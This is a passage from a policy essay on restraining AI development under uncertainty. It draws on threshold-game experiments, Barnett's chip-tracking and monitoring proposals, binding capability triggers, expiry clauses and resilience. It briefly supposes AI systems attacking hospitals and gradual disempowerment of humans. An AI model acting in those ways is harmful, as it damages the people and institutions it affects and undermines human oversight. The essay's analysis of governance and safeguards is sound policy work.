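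This method needs probabilities that nobody has for AI. It also treats the loss as a number, which people who fear human extinction may reject. But to use it, both sides have to state their assumptions.

### What groups do when the threshold is hidden

The calculation above has a single decision-maker. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when several people have to pay for restraint and don't know how much is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

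In some groups, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In others, it was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200, and the students learned the true value only after contributing. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that didn't know it, and they almost always failed to avoid the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

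This follows from the payoffs. Suppose a group that needs 150 chips has exactly 150. A player who holds back one of the expensive chips saves €1 but causes the catastrophe and loses €15, so nobody wants to hold back. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The player saves €1 and loses €0.20, which is €0.15 from the added risk and €0.05 that the chip would have paid her. The group loses €2, because each of its ten members loses €0.20. If everyone reasons this way, nobody buys the expensive chips and the pool falls to 100 or below. The catastrophe is then certain, and even the cheap chips are no longer worth buying.

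A single owner of all 200 chips would contribute every one, since each expensive chip costs €1 and returns €2. Uncertainty about the threshold gives one careful decision-maker a good reason to leave a large safety margin, but it tempts each of ten separate decision-makers to let the others pay for that margin.

Their second experiment, in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied how uncertain the threshold was. They found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided the loss, and wide ranges, where groups nearly always crossed the threshold. With the payoffs described above, the line falls at a range of about 16 chips. If the range is 10 chips wide, one chip reduces each player's expected loss by €1.50, which is more than the chip costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduction is only €0.75. Research that narrows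 the uncertainty can therefore have no effect for a long time and then suddenly make cooperation much easier.

### Do these results apply to states?

Negotiations between governments differ greatly from a game that a group of students plays once for a few euros. States meet repeatedly, can punish each other through trade, and can inspect before committing further. This should make cooperation easier than it was in the laboratory. It probably also helps that a few countries and companies control most advanced AI.

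Other differences make the problem harder for governments than it was for the students. The students all knew that a threshold existed, what range it lay in, and that crossing it would hurt them all equally. Governments disagree about whether AI has such a threshold. The students could gain only the price of their chips by crossing it, while a state may hope that a more capable system will give it an advantage over its rivals.

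The game's success rates are therefore of little use for predicting what states will do, but its incentives show that the size of the loss matters as well as the uncertainty. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, holding back a chip would have cost more than it saved, even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that believes crossing the threshold would destroy it has a strong reason to contribute if others do, but one that expects a moderate loss, mostly falling on other countries, has every reason to leave the contributing to them. Disagreement about how bad the outcome would be could therefore do more damage in diplomacy than it did in the experiment, where the players at least agreed on the odds.

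States, unlike the students, can also pick a somewhat arbitrary line and attach a definite penalty to crossing it. Suppose a treaty limits training to a stated amount of computation, and any state that exceeds the limit loses access to the other members' chips. Each state would then know what it would lose by exceeding the limit, even if nobody knew where the real threshold was. The penalty has to be believable, however. The students' proposed targets didn't save the groups whose threshold was uncertain.

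### Barnett's case for acting early

Because Barnett found no clear points of no return, he wants governments to act before they have clear signals. His five recommendations are meant to preserve their ability to restrain AI development later, at what he calls a relatively small cost today, without halting it now. Barnett does not rate how easily governments could undo each measure, so the third column below is a judgement based on what the measure involves.

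| Recommendation | What it would keep possible | How easily governments could undo it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track existing AI chips | Finding chips and moving them to monitored sites | Fairly easily | Officials could use the records to watch lawful users |
| Keep chip production in few places | Counting new chips as they leave the factory | Slowly, because factories take years to build | A few firms and states gain power over everyone else |
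| Develop ways to monitor chips | Allowing safe uses while stopping banned training | Easily until the monitors are inside the chips | An insecure monitor could expose trade secrets |
| Track AI capabilities | Knowing when restraint is needed | Easily | Tests often miss important abilities |
| Talk to rival powers | Enough trust for mutual inspection | Easily | Shared information could help a rival |

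Some of the details of Barnett's proposals are demanding. He wants new chips to contain a tamper-resistant mechanism that reports their location and can't be switched off, and to stop working if they don't report. He would restrict small buyers from purchasing chips directly and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. To track capabilities, he suggests requiring reports on AI abilities, incidents and chip stocks, protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps stationing inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as is done at American nuclear plants.

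He also points out that governments need much the same equipment to slow or steer AI as to halt it. A government that only wanted to require certain safety techniques would still have to know who was training what. The equipment is therefore worth investing in across more possible futures, but opponents also have a reason to resist it, because it would make a halt easier.

The most serious objection is that the measures concentrate power. A university that can't buy its own chips has to rent them, possibly from a company that also develops AI. A government that can disable any chip in a location it doesn't approve of could use that ability against a newspaper or an opposition party. The institutions meant to correct AI would then themselves be harder to correct. Courts and independent inspectors could limit the danger, but a government that wanted to abuse the system would have a motive to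 weaken them first.

Judged by option value, the recommendations don't deserve equal support. Reporting, whistleblower protection, research on monitoring and diplomacy resemble the measure that costs 5. They are useful even if the risk is low, and a later government could drop them. Keeping small buyers away from chips, or building a permanent off switch into every chip, is closer to the measure that costs 41. These measures may still be justified, but they need better evidence that restraint will be necessary, or strong limits on who may use them.

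Barnett could reply that the cheap measures won't be enough. If chips spread while reporting rules are still being written, governments may know exactly what is happening but be unable to stop it. This is a fair worry about smuggled chips in particular, because they are hard to recover. It supports tightening enforcement of existing export rules before adding new restrictions on ordinary buyers.

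### Triggers that people can't quietly move

A trigger, such as an AI company's capability threshold, is a plan in Quinn's sense, and it becomes hard to follow when people reach it. A company whose new model has just passed the limit, and whose competitor is about to release a model, will ask Tenenbaum and Raffman's question about stopping at 26 instead of 25. The company may even be right that one more step would be harmless, but it can say the same about the next step.

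In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which shows that a voluntary trigger can fail in this way. But a trigger that nobody could change would also be a mistake, because the first version will often measure the wrong thing. As a compromise, Quinn's rule is that people should revise a plan when they learn something they hadn't anticipated. They could usually have foreseen that a rival would be close behind or that stopping would be expensive.

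*Dynamic Choice* describes two ways for people to bind their future selves. The gentler one is a pension scheme that deducts money from monthly pay, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. AI companies could have a similar notice period for changing a trigger. If a change took effect only after six months, or only for models whose training hadn't begun, a company couldn't rewrite the limit for a model it had already built.

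The stricter method is to commit in advance and have others enforce the commitment. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company that writes its own trigger, runs the tests and decides on exceptions can release itself from its commitment. To be binding, a trigger needs someone outside the company who can order the response, and clear rules about when that person may grant an exception. This recreates the problem of concentrated power on a smaller scale, so the outsider's decisions should be open to appeal.

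### Who pays for the margin?

A trigger should come well before the most likely location of the threshold, but safety margins cost money and are easy to erode. Suppose experts think the agency's true minimum is between 70 and 110 caseworkers, with every value equally likely. Keeping one more caseworker within that range costs 50,000 and reduces the chance of a failed withdrawal by 2.5 percentage points. If a failure would cost 4 million, that reduction is worth 100,000, so the agency should keep all 110.

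But families who don't get their housing benefit may bear most of the 4 million cost. If only 1 million falls on the agency's own budget, its managers will value the extra caseworker at 25,000 and let her go. They have the same incentive as a student who holds back a chip. Either the law has to set the margin, or the agency has to bear more of the loss it causes.

A margin tends to look like waste. Nothing happens when the agency goes from 110 caseworkers to 109, and whoever proposes the cut can point this out. It helps to treat 110 as the limit, so that going below it requires a public decision even though everyone knows 109 might be enough.

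### Rules that expire

Premature rules are a danger with a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A legislature may regulate the size of models and then find that the risk comes from how people combine small ones. By then, companies have built their businesses around the old rule and will defend it. An expiry date reduces this risk by making the legislature review the rule.

In the earlier example, the measure that was hard to undo had an expected cost of 41. If it has an expiry clause, and the legislature lets it lapse nine times out of ten when it proves unnecessary, the expected cost falls to 8.6. But lobbyists might also kill the rule when it is needed. If that happens one time in ten, while the means of restraint are still at risk, it adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3. The total of 11.6 is still far better than 41 but no better than waiting a year for decisive evidence.

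So an expiry date is most useful on the parts of a rule that are likely to become outdated, such as a computation limit or a list of tests. It makes less sense for parts that would take years to rebuild, such as the chip register or the inspectorate. If a legislature lets these lapse, a later one could pass the same law again in a week but still have nobody to enforce it.

### Can resilience replace restraint?

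A great advantage of resilience is that it doesn't require knowing where the threshold is. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack by an AI system whether or not the system has crossed a line set in advance. Resilience also avoids much of the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, because a hospital gets most of the benefit of its own backups even if no other hospital has any. People who see AI as a normal technology have good reason to favour resilience.

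In the option-value example, suppose that better defences reduce the loss from 1,000 to 600. The expected loss from doing nothing then falls from 30 to 18, so those defences are worth up to 12. Defences and restraint partly replace each other, since preserving the means of restraint would now save 18 instead of 30, but that is still more than the 5 it would cost.

Resilience also takes time to build. Even if AI helps hospitals find the weaknesses in their software, they still have to install the repairs, and an attacker needs only one weakness they haven't fixed. Resilience is also poor protection against a loss that leaves nobody able to recover, or against gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no attack to recover from. For gradual disempowerment, resilience would have to mean keeping people who can do the work, check the results and refuse an order, such as the agency's caseworkers.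 Keeping them also helps preserve the option to restrain AI.

### A good precaution usually looks unnecessary

If a hundred governments each spent 5 on preserving the means of restraint, then with the same invented numbers, restraint would never become necessary in 90 of them. In another seven it would, but the means would have survived without the spending. The spending would make a difference in only three. It would still be the right decision for all one hundred, although in 97 of them an opponent could later say, correctly, that it had achieved nothing.

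False alarms are a political problem even for well-designed policies. People who have watched several deadlines pass will trust later ones less, even if one of them is correct. The problem is worse when the precaution is a halt that stops useful work and eliminates jobs, and milder when it is only keeping a register or running a drill.

Decision-makers can reduce the damage by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. When the agency monitored its caseworkers' test scores, a low alarm limit detected a decline sooner, but a high one gave fewer false alarms. The agency could use both, ordering a drill at the low limit and stopping the handover of new work to the AI at the high one. An AI company could likewise set a low trigger for having outsiders examine a model and a higher one for pausing its training.

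They can also publish their estimates beforehand. If a minister says at the start that the chip register has a 3 per cent chance of being decisive, a quiet decade won't prove her wrong. Her critics can still argue that the true figure was 0.1 per cent, which would mean that the register cost 5 to save an expected 1 and that she should have spent the money on something else.
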